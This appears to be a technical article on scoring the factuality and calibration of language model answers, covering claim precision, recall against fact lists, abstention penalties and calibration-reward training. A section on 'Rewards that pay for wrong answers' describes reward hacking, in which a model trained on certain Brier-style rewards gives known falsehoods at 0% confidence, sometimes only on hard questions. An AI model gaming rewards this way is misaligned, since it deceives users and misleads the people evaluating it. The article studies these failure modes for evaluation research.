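Graders can also leave the replies unchanged and publish separate counts of hedged right answers, hedged wrong answers, unhedged right answers, unhedged wrong answers and abstentions. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) argues for reporting how often a model hedges and how often it is "wrong but confident", because a change in the instructions can alter the mix of errors without changing what the model can do. Readers can then decide for themselves how much a hedge is worth, but the counts don't produce a ranking, and they depend on a consistent rule for what counts as a hedge. No count is safe to use alone, because a model can, for example, reduce its "wrong but confident" rate to zero by hedging every answer. That rate has to appear next to the share of right answers that the model hedged.

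## How are omissions scored in a long answer?

A grader can count the questions a model skips in a quiz, and can mark a hedge because it appears in the reply. A fact omitted from a long answer is harder to detect. When a user asks "Who is David Fincher?", nobody has listed the facts the reply should contain, and a biography that never mentions *Fight Club* can read as smoothly as one that does.

### Checking claim by claim

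The usual method scores only what the reply contains. A language model first splits the text into short claims, each of which can be true or false on its own. "Fincher, who was born in Denver in 1962, directed *Fight Club*" becomes three claims, about his birthplace, his birth year and the film. A second step checks each claim against a trusted source, such as Wikipedia or a set of search results. If the source supports *S* of the *n* claims, the reply's precision is *S*/*n*. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 and tested on biographies, made this method popular.

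Precision favours short replies. Suppose three models answer the question about Fincher. Brief writes "David Fincher is an American film director. He directed *Fight Club*." Those two sentences contain three claims, all true. Medium makes 20 claims, all true. Full makes 40 claims, of which 32 are true. Brief and Medium both score 100% for precision and Full scores 80%, although Full makes more than ten times as many true claims as Brief.

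Adding a claim raises a reply's expected precision only if the claim is more likely to be right than the reply's existing claims. Scoring by precision therefore favors omitting from Full any claim that is only 75% likely to be right. Adding an uncertain claim to Brief can lower its precision but cannot raise it.

The score also depends on how finely the splitter divides the reply into claims. A reply with one true sentence and one false one has a precision of 50% if each sentence counts as one claim, but 75% if the true sentence is split into three. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found precision scores to be sensitive to the splitting method.

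### Two corrections for length

FActScore's software includes a length penalty. If a reply has fewer than ten claims, the program multiplies its precision by exp(1 − 10/*n*), where *n* is the number of claims. The factor is about 0.90 for nine claims, 0.37 for five and 0.10 for three, so Brief, which has three, drops from 100% to about 10%. There is no penalty from ten claims upwards, so a reply with ten true claims scores the same as one with a hundred. The FActScore average excludes replies that decline to answer, just as an average Brier score excludes skipped questions.

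Jerry Wei and colleagues replaced the penalty with a measure of recall in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). Without a list of the facts a reply should contain, they chose a number *K* of true claims that would count as a full answer. Recall is then *S*/*K*, capped at 1, and F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and this recall. Until a reply reaches the cap,

F1@K = 2*S*/(*n* + *K*).

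The ranking of the three replies depends on *K*.

| Reply | Claims | True | Precision | F1@K, *K* = 20 | F1@K, *K* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 3 | 3 | 100% | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Medium | 20 | 20 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Full | 40 | 32 | 80% | 0.89 | 0.80 |

Medium has the same precision in both columns, but its recall falls from 100% to 50% when *K* doubles. Medium ranks first when *K* is below 25, and Full ranks first above 25. Which ranking is right depends on how much the reader needs, not on any fact about Fincher. Someone who wants a paragraph for a film programme needs a low *K*, and someone preparing an interview needs a high one.

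Until a reply has *K* true claims, F1@K rewards guessing in the same way as SimpleQA's F-score. At *K* = 40, Brief would gain by adding any claim with more than a 7% chance of being right. Once a reply has *K* true claims, recall can't rise further, and another claim helps only if it is more likely to be true than the average claim already there.

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, object to setting *K*, as Jerry Wei and colleagues do, to the median number of claims in the replies of a group of models. If every model in the group made more claims, the standard for a complete answer would rise even though the questions were the same. No choice of *K* can fix a second problem, which is that F1@K counts true claims regardless of which ones they are. Brief could therefore reach the cap by listing the running time of every film Fincher has made.

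### Comparing the reply with a list

The alternative is to write a list of what a good answer should contain. Ellen Voorhees proposed a version of this in 2003 for testing question-answering systems. Assessors collected small pieces of information, called "nuggets", and labelled each one "vital" or "okay". Recall is the share of nuggets that the answer includes. Language models now do much of this work.

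Jafari and colleagues retrieve documents about the question, have a model extract short facts from them, and merge duplicates. A judge model then decides whether the reply covers each fact. A fact counts as covered only if a careful reader who had nothing but the reply would be confident that the fact was true.

Jafari and colleagues applied this method to six models on 183 biographies and on 200 prompts from each of two broader sets, LongFact and LongForm. The best model covered only 10.9% of the listed facts on biographies and 8.5% on LongForm, but 44.4% on LongFact. They conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall. That fits their results on biographies and LongForm, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

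The same results show that longer replies aren't always more complete. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about 8.1 claims for every fact on the list, with 44.4% recall and 28.6% precision. GPT-4o mini made 5.2 claims per listed fact, with almost the same recall (42.6%) but higher precision (38.6%).

The low figures probably reflect the lists and documents as much as the models. The highest precision on biographies was only 14.1%, but most of the failed claims were missing from the retrieved documents rather than contradicted by them, so some may well have been true. The instructions for extracting facts also call for "something unusual about the topic" and discourage general statements. A list made this way could leave out that Fincher is a film director and include his least-known commercial, which would give a sensible short biography poor recall.

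Judging whether a reply covers a fact is another source of error. *LongRecall* (2025) breaks the comparison into steps that a person can inspect. It reports fewer facts wrongly marked as covered or as missing than methods that match words or ask a model for one overall verdict, but it still treats completeness on fully open-ended questions as an unsolved problem. Some measures list subtopics instead of facts. Subtopics are easier to agree on, but a reply could cover "drug interactions" without mentioning ibuprofen.

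### When the missing fact is the one that matters

The grader can also weight the facts on the list. In Jafari and colleagues' method, a judge model rates each fact from 1 to 5 on relevance to the question and on salience, meaning how central the fact is to the topic. Each rating *r* is converted to (*r* − 1)/4, and the fact's weight is the sum of the two results, or a weighted sum if one matters more to the grader. Weighted recall is the total weight of the covered facts divided by the total weight of all facts on the list.

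Suppose a patient on warfarin asks about painkillers, and the list has four facts. The ratings here are invented.

| Fact | Relevance | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding | 5 | 5 | 2.00 |
| Paracetamol is usually safer | 5 | 4 | 1.75 |
| Warfarin slows clotting | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Warfarin was first sold as a rat poison | 1 | 2 | 0.25 |

A reply that covers everything except the ibuprofen warning has an unweighted recall of 75%, while one that covers only the first two facts has 50%. With weighting, the second reply scores higher, at 75% compared with 60% for the first. Even so, 60% seems high for a reply that leaves out the warning the patient most needed.

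When Jafari and colleagues used weights to rank the facts, they found that models cover a few highly important facts fairly well and the full set of relevant facts less reliably. This is reassuring if the ratings are right. But the relevance and salience ratings both come from a single model, and they partly measure the same thing, because the instructions to the judge define salience as importance for answering the question, which is close to the definition of relevance.

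Wanner and colleagues tested whether existing scores change when an answer omits its most important fact. They had a model write long replies to 6,733 questions from six existing sets. The model then produced two altered versions of each reply, one with the most important fact removed and one with that fact made false. For example, one question asks which tribe Geronimo was a chief of, and the original reply names the Apache. The shortened version omits the tribe but still says that he was not a hereditary chief and describes his resistance to American and Mexican forces.

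FActScore gave the original and shortened replies about the same score, and the falsified ones only about 5% to 7% less. On open-ended questions, the shortened replies averaged 20.0 claims, compared with 29.0 in the originals. On questions with a single answer, they averaged 16.9, compared with 22.4. Precision therefore stayed about the same even though the replies had lost between a quarter and a third of their content, including the part that answered the question.

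The falsified replies are a less clean test. The one about Geronimo calls him a leader of the Sioux and then, in the same sentence, a member of the Chiricahua Apache. It can also be hard to say what is missing. In another example, a reply to the question of how many planets are in the solar system lists all eight without giving the number. Wanner and colleagues treat the key information as absent, although a reader could count the planets.

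The VITAL measures consider only vital information. One is precision, the share of the reply's vital claims that are supported. Another is the share of vital facts on the reference list that the reply includes. Two further measures are yes-or-no flags, one for whether any vital claim lacks support and the other for whether any vital fact is missing.

Only the measures that use the reference list can reliably detect an omission. For the others, a model picks out the vital claims from the reply itself, and it finds some even when the reply no longer contains the answer. On single-answer questions, the shortened replies still had 3.6 "vital" claims on average, down from 4.3. If all of those claims are true, the reply gets perfect vital precision without answering the question.

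The alarm for missing facts, which goes off if a reply omits any vital fact, works better for single-answer questions than for open-ended ones. Single-answer questions had about three vital facts each and open-ended ones about ten. If a reply has a 90% chance of including each vital fact, independently of the others, it will set off the alarm about 28% of the time on single-answer questions and 65% on open-ended ones. Weighted recall seems the better choice for open-ended questions such as "Tell me about George Washington", because the alarm would go off for most good replies.

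### True sentences that mislead

An omission can mislead the reader as well as leave them uninformed. Suppose the patient on warfarin asks whether ibuprofen would help a sore back, and a model replies, "Ibuprofen relieves back pain. You can buy it without a prescription. Most people who take it for a few days have no serious side effects." Every sentence is true, but the patient will probably conclude that ibuprofen is safe to take, because people expect a helpful speaker to mention a serious danger. The philosopher Paul Grice made this expectation central to his account of conversation. Psychologists call the deliberate use of true statements to mislead "paltering".

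This reply has a precision of 100%. Checking it against a reference list would reveal the missing warning, but a reply that only described how ibuprofen was invented would get the same mark for that fact. If the patient began with a credence of 0.5 that the combination was dangerous, the history of ibuprofen would leave it at 0.5, while the misleading reply might lower it to 0.2. Goldman's method of comparing people's credences before and after would record a loss of 0.3 for the misleading reply and none for the history.

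Measuring readers' beliefs is slow and expensive. A cheaper check would reverse the coverage test of Jafari and colleagues. The grader would list false conclusions that matter, such as "ibuprofen is safe with warfarin", and ask whether a careful reader with only the reply would come to believe them. The grader wouldn't have to judge whether the model meant to mislead, but someone would have to foresee the false conclusions, and the judge model would have to assess the reply's overall impression as well as its literal content.

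Admitting an omission can prevent the false impression. If the reply adds "I don't know how ibuprofen interacts with your other medicines", the patient knows to ask a pharmacist. Yet that sentence adds nothing to the score under precision, F1@K or the recall measure of Jafari and colleagues, because none of them has the separate mark for abstention that single-question benchmarks use. A grader with a list of facts can easily fix this by marking each fact as stated, contradicted, openly left out or silently left out. Without these four marks, a reply that says ibuprofen is safe gets the same recall as one that doesn't mention it, and the error lowers only precision, where it counts as one false claim among many.

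### Checking claims with qualifications

Long replies contain many qualified claims, and splitting the text can distort them. If the splitter drops "may" from "paracetamol may affect your blood tests", it creates a stronger claim than the model made. Keeping the word can make a claim hard to refute, as in "Fincher may have been born in 1950". The splitter can also separate a warning at the top of a reply that its dates are uncertain from the dates themselves, so the grader checks each date as a plain assertion.

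*FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) deals with part of this problem by sorting the pieces of a reply into types, such as facts, claims, instructions, questions and disclaimers, and checking only the facts and claims. A "fact" is an objective statement, such as one giving the memory bandwidth of a graphics card. A "claim" may depend on context or opinion, such as the statement that two cards differ by a "relatively small" amount. The system searches the web for up to five rounds and labels each item supported, unsupported or undecidable. Undecidable items are ambiguous, partly correct or missing context.

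Their hallucination score, where lower is better, is

*H* = (*C* + *αU*)/√*V*,

where *C* is the number of unsupported items, *U* the number of undecidable ones and *V* the number checked. They set *α* to 0.5, so an undecidable item costs half as much as an unsupported one. A reply with 16 checked items, of which two are unsupported and four undecidable, scores (2 + 2)/4 = 1.

The square root makes the score a compromise between an error rate and an error count. If the reply doubles in length with the same proportion of errors, its precision stays the same but *H* rises from 1 to 1.41. Adding an item lowers *H*, on average, only if its expected penalty is less than about half the average penalty for the items already there. *H* therefore penalizes long replies even more than precision does, and a single true sentence gets a perfect 0. This matters less for the original purpose of *H*, finding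 1,000 real user prompts that tend to bring out errors, but *H* would be a poor way to choose the most helpful model.

The half penalty for undecidable items affects rankings. Llama 3.1 405B did no better than the much smaller 70B version, and Fatahi Bayat and colleagues attribute this to its more subjective replies, which produced more undecidable items. Penalizing these items is reasonable, since a reader can't use a claim that nobody can check. But the lower penalty also means that the score for a falsehood depends on its wording. The penalty is 1 if the falsehood is stated plainly, 0.5 if it is vague enough to be undecidable, and zero if the system classifies it as a disclaimer.

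### Average or total?

Philosophers face a similar choice when they compare people who have opinions on different numbers of propositions, but the standard theory of accuracy mostly doesn't address it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents them, the measures that Williams and Pettigrew derive come in families, with a separate measure for each set of propositions. A rule for comparing two people on the same ten propositions isn't enough to compare someone who has ten opinions with someone who has a thousand.

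Carr addresses the missing comparison in *Epistemic Expansions*. She mainly considers people who acquire new concepts, such as someone who sees red for the first time and can now think thoughts they couldn't before. She argues that giving up a concept is sometimes irrational, and that explaining why requires comparing the states before and after.

In one of her examples, someone has a credence of 0.8 in a truth and then forms an opinion on a second question, with a credence of 0.6 in the true answer. The Brier penalties are 0.04 and 0.16, so forming the second opinion raises the average penalty from 0.04 to 0.10, even though that opinion favors the true answer. The person would also expect a better average without the second opinion, because by their own credences the expected penalties are 0.16 for the first and 0.24 for the second.

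Carr shows that choosing how to combine the scores means deciding what value to give to having no opinion. The measures for long answers correspond fairly closely to the ways of combining scores that she describes.

| Way of combining | What no opinion is worth | Counterpart for a long reply |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the penalties | as much as a perfect opinion | number of false claims |
| Take the average | as much as the person's average opinion | precision |
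| Add up the credit | as little as the worst opinion | number of true claims |
| Add up the gains over a neutral credence | as much as a neutral opinion | true claims minus a fixed price for each false one |

She rejects the first two because, under either, the best policy is to have opinions only about things that are certain, such as "either it will rain or it won't". A model scored on precision likewise does best by writing one sentence that can't be wrong.

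Adding up credit has the opposite fault, because any opinion that isn't as wrong as possible raises the total. Being certain of both a proposition and its negation also raises it, since one of the two must be true. Carr doesn't rule out adding up credit, because she thinks a new concept might always be worth having, but the method is clearly wrong for a long reply. A biography that gave Fincher's birth year as 1961, 1962 and 1963 would get credit for one true claim and lose nothing for the two false ones.

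The fourth option seems the most sensible, but it requires a neutral credence, which is as hard to choose here as it was for a skipped open question. Carr accepts that the choice may be partly arbitrary. The penalty for a false claim plays the same role in a long reply, and it sets a confidence threshold for each claim as it does for single questions.

Even this option can favour quantity over quality to an extreme degree. Pettigrew imagines Phoebe, who has very accurate credences in a million propositions, and Daphne, who has credences in the same million and 999 million others, all only slightly more accurate than inaccurate. Suppose Phoebe has a credence of 0.99 in each truth and Daphne has 0.51, and each credence is scored by how far its Brier penalty falls below 0.25, the penalty for a credence of 0.5. Phoebe then gains about 0.25 on each proposition and Daphne about 0.01. Although Phoebe's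 average is 25 times Daphne's, Daphne's total is about 40 times Phoebe's.

Pettigrew compares this with a problem in population ethics, the study of how to rank populations of different sizes. Derek Parfit observed that if we judge populations by their total welfare, a huge population whose lives are barely worth living can count as better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. He called this the repugnant conclusion.

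A long reply can outscore a short, accurate one by including many uncertain claims. If a true claim earns one point and a false one loses one, a reply with 1,000 claims, each 51% likely to be true, scores 20 on average. A reply with ten certain truths scores 10. Few readers would prefer the first reply, since about 490 of its claims would be false. If a false claim loses nine points instead, that reply gets a large negative score, but 1,000 claims that are each 91% likely to be true would still average 100 and beat the ten certain ones. This result is easier to accept, because a reader who considers an error nine times as bad as a missed truth should want each of those claims, if they all matter. Usually they don't all matter, and reading them takes time.

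Talbot (2019), in *Repugnant Accuracy*, argues that the only plausible way to avoid the problem is to say that accurate credences in some propositions have little or no value. He proves that this view is incompatible with the standard arguments from accuracy to the laws of probability, which is a serious problem for philosophers who rely on those arguments. Someone grading replies can accept the view because they aren't trying to derive the laws of probability. Goldman had already limited V-value to questions that interest someone.

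A reference list limits credit in a long reply to the facts it contains. Every reply to a question is scored against the same list, so total credit and average credit per listed fact rank the replies in the same order. Errors need a separate penalty because a model can make false claims about things that aren't on the list. One workable score adds up the listed facts that the reply states, weighted by importance, and subtracts a fixed penalty for each false claim, whether or not it concerns a listed fact. An unlisted detail, such as a film's running time, would then earn nothing if right and lose points if wrong. A model could take more risk on an important fact than on a minor one, because the important fact would earn more credit. That may be too permissive for drug warnings, where the most important facts are often also the most dangerous to get wrong, so the penalty there should rise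 with the fact's weight.

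## Do models answer better when told of such scores or trained on them?

A prompt can include the scoring rule, and developers can train a model on the score itself. Either could help the model give more right answers, state its confidence more accurately, or withhold answers that would probably lose points.

A model doesn't follow the scoring just by abstaining more often. Sorter is certain of five answers, all right, and 60% confident in five others, three of them right. If an error loses 3 points, Sorter scores 2 by answering everything and 5 by withholding its uncertain answers. Withholding five answers at random would score 1 on average, and withholding all ten would score 0. If an error loses only half a point, answering everything scores 7, and withholding the uncertain answers lowers that to 5. To follow the scoring, a model has to withhold the answers it is least confident in, and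 withhold fewer when errors lose fewer points.

### Four leading models on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues tested announced penalties as part of their case for open rubrics. They asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, first alone and then with the scoring added. Under that scoring, abstaining earned 0%, 50%, 75% or 90% of full credit, which is equivalent to losing 0, 1, 3 or 9 points for an error. They also ran each version with the consistency check described earlier, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree.

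The table gives right answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions. The stated scoring is the version equivalent to a one-point penalty.

| Model | Question alone | Scoring stated | Question alone, with check | Scoring stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 | 52 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 | 28 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 | 21 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

Telling models how they would be scored raised every model's score, by 3 to 20 points. The check alone worked about as well or better, and using both worked best. Neither method gives a model new facts, so most of the gain probably comes from withholding wrong answers.

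The models generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so a model that never answered would have scored higher.

In the version with no penalty, the models were told never to abstain. Claude Opus 4.5's raw accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, while the other three gained at most a point. Claude had more room to gain because, by subtraction, it had abstained on about 33% of questions when given only the question. If it answered all of those when told to guess, it got only about 9 in every 33 right. Abstaining on them was therefore sensible under a one-point penalty and lowered its score only under raw accuracy.

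### Models that keep answering

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that ten other models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, responded much less. A right answer earned 1 point, "ABSTAIN" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost up to 100 points, depending on the prompt. The models also stated their confidence. The hardest questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level academic problems.

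The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty, and their stated confidence hardly changed. On HLE, at penalties of 10 or more, all ten models scored far below zero. Measured as outcome minus threshold, their scores ranged from a high of −0.52 for Gemini 3 Flash to a low of −0.86 for Gemma 3n. Answering every question wrongly would score between −0.91 and −0.99.

Wang and colleagues then overrode the models' decisions with a simple rule that withheld any answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold. Every score rose, and GPT-5 nano's went from −0.69 to −0.004. They conclude that the models have useful information about their own uncertainty but don't act on it.

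That describes GPT-5 nano well. Its stated confidence averaged 51%, although answering requires 91% even at a penalty of 10, and only 19% of its decisions matched what its own confidence implied. It fits the thinking version of Qwen3-Next less well. That model's stated confidence averaged 94%, with a calibration error of 0.82, so much of its problem was overconfidence. The rule improved its score only from −0.79 to −0.37. All ten models still scored below zero with the rule, so on HLE their stated confidence was not good enough to make them worth consulting at these penalties.

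Stated confidence was more useful on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions on which all ten models were better calibrated. Nine of the ten had average scores above zero across all the penalties even when they made their own decisions, and the rule raised GPT-5 mini's average from 0.25 to 0.32.

The wording of the prompt may have encouraged the models to answer, but it can't be the main explanation. The prompt asked each model to "provide your best answer" just after explaining that it could abstain. A second prompt, which told the models to reply "ABSTAIN" if they were not confident enough, made almost no difference.

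### Paying for "I don't know"

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models they would get 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining with "I don't know". Under this scoring, a model should answer only when it is more than 70% sure. The researchers also asked for a confidence level and listed five principles in the prompt, such as not making assumptions without evidence. After each abstention, the model had to give its best guess, which showed whether the withheld answer would have been right.

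The main tests used PopQA, a question set with many obscure facts. Zong and colleagues report answer rates and error rates, and we can calculate the score under the announced payoffs from these. The table shows the scores for GPT-5 mini, including scores under the same payoffs for prompts that didn't mention them.

| Prompt | Answer rate | Right, among answers | Points per question |
|---|---|---|---|
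| Question alone | 97% | 47% | −0.05 |
| I-CALM without payoffs | 76% | 57% | 0.20 |
| I-CALM | 56% | 65% | 0.34 |
| I-CALM without confidence | 25% | 74% | 0.42 |
| "Say 'I don't know' if uncertain" | 29% | 78% | 0.45 |
| Never answering | 0% | – | 0.40 |

Telling GPT-5 mini the payoffs made it withhold more answers and made it better at withholding the wrong ones. With the full prompt, it withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and 19% of those that would have been right. The gap between those shares was 44 points, compared with 33 when the prompt left out the payoffs.

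I-CALM scored less than a model that never answers, because 65% of its answers were right, and under Zong and colleagues' payoffs answering beats abstaining only if more than 70% are right. The plain instruction to say "I don't know" scored higher under the same payoffs without announcing them, though Zong and colleagues regard its low answer rate as excessive abstention. If "I don't know" earned nothing, the two prompts would score about the same, at 0.16 points each. The plain instruction is also unreliable across models, since Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of the questions when given it.

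In a further test of GPT-5 mini, Zong and colleagues multiplied one payoff at a time by a hundred. The model's abstentions followed the threshold only loosely.

| Right / wrong / "I don't know" | Threshold | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / −1 / 0.4 | 70% | 48% | 10% |
| 1 / −100 / 0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 9% |
| 100 / −1 / 0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 6% |
| 1 / −1 / 40 | never answer | 78% | 32% |

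When a wrong answer lost 100 points, the model should have withheld nearly everything, but its behaviour didn't change. When a right answer earned 100 points, it should have guessed at almost every question, but it still withheld 40% of its wrong answers. It responded most to a huge reward for abstaining, but it kept answering even though abstaining earned more than any answer could. Multiplying all three point values by the same amount made little difference, which is correct because the threshold for answering stays the same.

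### Following the wording instead of the number

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* most clearly distinguishes abstaining more from abstaining at the right threshold. Its main tests used 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues used. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of the questions on average, and all 12 scored lower than they would have by abstaining on every question. Adding one line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention to 91%.

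That jump alone does not show that the models had started to obey the rule. With the extra line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered average abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Abstention was already 93% at the lower threshold, which left little room for an increase. But four other models given the same line abstained between 38% and 66% of the time, and raising the threshold increased their abstention by at most 3.4 points.

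Without the extra line, the higher threshold made the 12 models abstain *less*, by 5.5 points. On average, the models declined to answer 13.5% of questions at some threshold and then answered them at a stricter one. One model did this on 40% of questions. No fixed estimate of the chance of being right could justify both decisions. Other wording changes also had large effects. Telling the model to say "I don't know" when it didn't know the answer, without giving a threshold, produced 55% abstention. Two paraphrases of the 75% rule produced 35% and 10%.

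These models might be able to apply the rule but unable to judge how likely they are to be right. To check, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* gave each model its own answer and the probability that it was correct, then had the model choose whether to give the answer or abstain. On a measure where perfect rule-following scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the 12 models averaged 0.037. Some relied partly on their own assessment of the answer instead of the supplied probability, so the test doesn't purely measure whether they can apply the rule.

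Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better, scoring 0.46 and 0.31, but raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased abstention on their own answers by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. Evidently, a model that can compare a supplied number with a threshold won't necessarily do the same with its own uncertainty.

These are small models, and the flagship models on SimpleQA responded more. But larger models can also miss the threshold by abstaining too often. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites a result by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%, when it should have withheld only the answers it was least confident in.

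### Training on correctness minus the Brier loss

Developers who can retrain a model can use the score in training instead of relying on the prompt. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Damani and colleagues call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, gives an answer and states its confidence, and its reward is the correct-minus-Brier score.

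Their theorem proves the two properties of that score described earlier, that a model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and by stating its confidence honestly. The same holds for other proper scoring rules with bounded penalties, if the reward for correctness is large enough. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will produce this behaviour.

Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model would often lack the information it needed. They compared RLCR with training on correctness alone, and with a two-model system that used a separate classifier to estimate confidence in the correctness-trained model's answers. They then tested every system on six other question sets, covering trivia, common sense, science and mathematics.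 In the table, the combined score is the share of right answers minus the Brier score.

| Model | HotpotQA: right | Brier | Combined | Six other sets: right | Brier | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | −0.13 | 53.3% | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.26 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Correctness plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.41 | 53.9% | 0.27 | 0.27 |
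| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.41 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.35 |

On HotpotQA, training on correctness raised accuracy by 23 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from practice with the answer format, since the grader required an exact match with the answer key. RLCR's advantage over correctness training comes entirely from more accurate confidence estimates. The two-model system matches RLCR's combined score but requires training and running a second model.

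RLCR's advantage over the two-model system appears on the other six sets. Correctness training added almost no right answers there and made confidence worse than before training, whereas RLCR halved the original Brier score. RLCR's confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better than the classifier's, scoring 0.68 against 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. The improvement carried over only partly, as RLCR's calibration error rose from 0.03 on HotpotQA to 0.21 on the new sets.

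RLCR trains the model to answer every question and state its confidence in each answer, so none of these gains came from answering less. A reader or a program still has to decide which answers to use.

In their mathematics experiments, Damani and colleagues trained one model on 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty before applying RLCR. This version had the best calibration, but its accuracy on other subjects fell significantly, perhaps because the extra training made it forget some of what it had learned.

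Ordinary training can also change a model's confidence without changing its knowledge. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* compared successive training stages of its four open models on multiple-choice questions. After the models were trained on preferences between answers, overconfidence rose by 0.093 on average while accuracy stayed nearly the same.

### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

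A model trained on the Brier score alone, without the point for correctness, could look perfectly calibrated while getting everything wrong, by giving answers it knows are false and stating 0% confidence in them.

Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards avoid this. They call a reward "non-hackable" if honest confidence scores best and if an honest model's expected reward rises with its chance of being right. The pure Brier and logarithmic rewards fail the second condition. So does one point for correctness minus *k* times the Brier penalty, if *k* is above 1. An honest answer with probability *p* of being right then earns

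*p*(1 − *k* + *kp*)

on average, which is negative whenever *p* is below 1 − 1/*k*. At *k* = 2, a model does better to give a known falsehood on every question where its best answer has less than a 50% chance. At *k* = 4, the figure is 75%. With one point for correctness minus the ordinary logarithmic penalty, it is about 65%.

A model trained on such a reward could answer easy questions properly and give up only on hard ones. This would be harder to notice than a total collapse because many answers would still be right and calibration would improve. Tan and colleagues found that this selective behaviour can arise on practical datasets under rewards that permit it, while non-hackable rewards resisted it. They count "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so abstaining with 0% confidence would earn the same reward as a deliberate falsehood at the same confidence, though it would be much better for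 the user.

They also linked non-hackable rewards to announced penalties by proving that every such reward is an average of fixed-penalty payoffs over some mix of thresholds, plus constants that favour right answers at least as much as wrong ones. The mix determines how much overconfidence and underconfidence each lower the expected reward. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Under correctness minus the Brier loss, stating either 90% or 50% confidence instead of 70% lowers the expected reward by 0.04. Under the average in which a right answer is worth 1 at every threshold, stating 90% lowers it by 0.13 and stating 50% by 0.05.

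In the experiments, models trained on a reward that favoured overconfidence or underconfidence tended to lean the same way, compared with models trained on the other rewards. A developer of a medical model might reasonably choose a reward that favours underconfidence, though the model's stated confidence would then tend to be too low for users who took it literally.

### Training the decision to abstain

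A simpler reward has three values, such as 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for an error. The model doesn't have to state its confidence, but it learns only one threshold for answering, here 50% confidence.

Such training can go wrong at the start. A model that answers everything and is right 40% of the time averages −0.2, so it would gain by abstaining on every question. If it learns to do that, it may get stuck, because common training methods reinforce the better of several replies to the same question, and none is better when they are all "I don't know". *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites work by Che and colleagues on this collapse into constant abstention.

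Mohamadi and colleagues used a method called Reinforced Hesitation to train a separate model for each penalty. At high penalties, these models did better than a confidence threshold applied from outside. A single model given the penalty in its prompt responded to it only weakly. Wu and colleagues, whose behavioural calibration averages the payoff over many thresholds, also found that a model trained by reinforcement learning with the threshold in its prompt made decisions that were insensitive to it. Applying a threshold to the model's stated confidence afterwards did improve the score. Training a separate model for each penalty is practical for a service with one kind of user, but not for a general assistant.

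*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* tried to teach OLMo 3 7B to follow a stated threshold, using examples instead of rewards. The training set had 2,276 TriviaQA questions with thresholds of 50% and 90%. The examples gave an answer only if the model's estimated chance of being right was above the threshold. After training, the model answered 31% of test questions at a threshold of 50% but only 17% at a threshold of 30%, where it should have answered more. At 75%, it answered 1%.

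A second version, trained on four thresholds, answered 64% of questions at a threshold of 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. At thresholds of 40% and 60%, which it hadn't seen in training, it scored higher than a model that never answers, but at 75% it did not.

Placing the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question made both versions answer most questions again. The first version's answer rate at the 75% threshold rose from 1% to over 93%, and the second version went back to answering 93% of the time. The first version had learned to abstain in a way that depended on the exact form of the prompt. Training hadn't damaged its knowledge, since it got at least as many questions right as before training when told never to abstain.

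The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B. When each error lost 3 points, the trained model scored 0.088 per question, up from −0.054 before training. This was a single training run, but it shows that the failure on OLMo 3 doesn't apply to every model.

### Filtering answers afterwards

The alternative is to let the model answer everything and have a separate program withhold the weaker answers. The filter in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* prompts the model to judge whether its answer is true and reads the probability it assigns to "true". It then uses questions with known answers to convert that probability into an expected success rate, and withholds the answer if the rate is below the threshold.

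On OLMo 3 at a 75% threshold, this filter scored 0.036 per question, while the version trained on two thresholds scored 0.004, not clearly better than answering nothing. Without the conversion, filtering on the raw probability scored −0.887. The conversion also needed enough data. With 100 known answers, the filter scored worse than answering nothing, and with 200 it scored slightly better. At a 90% threshold, it scored just below answering nothing even with 2,540 known answers.

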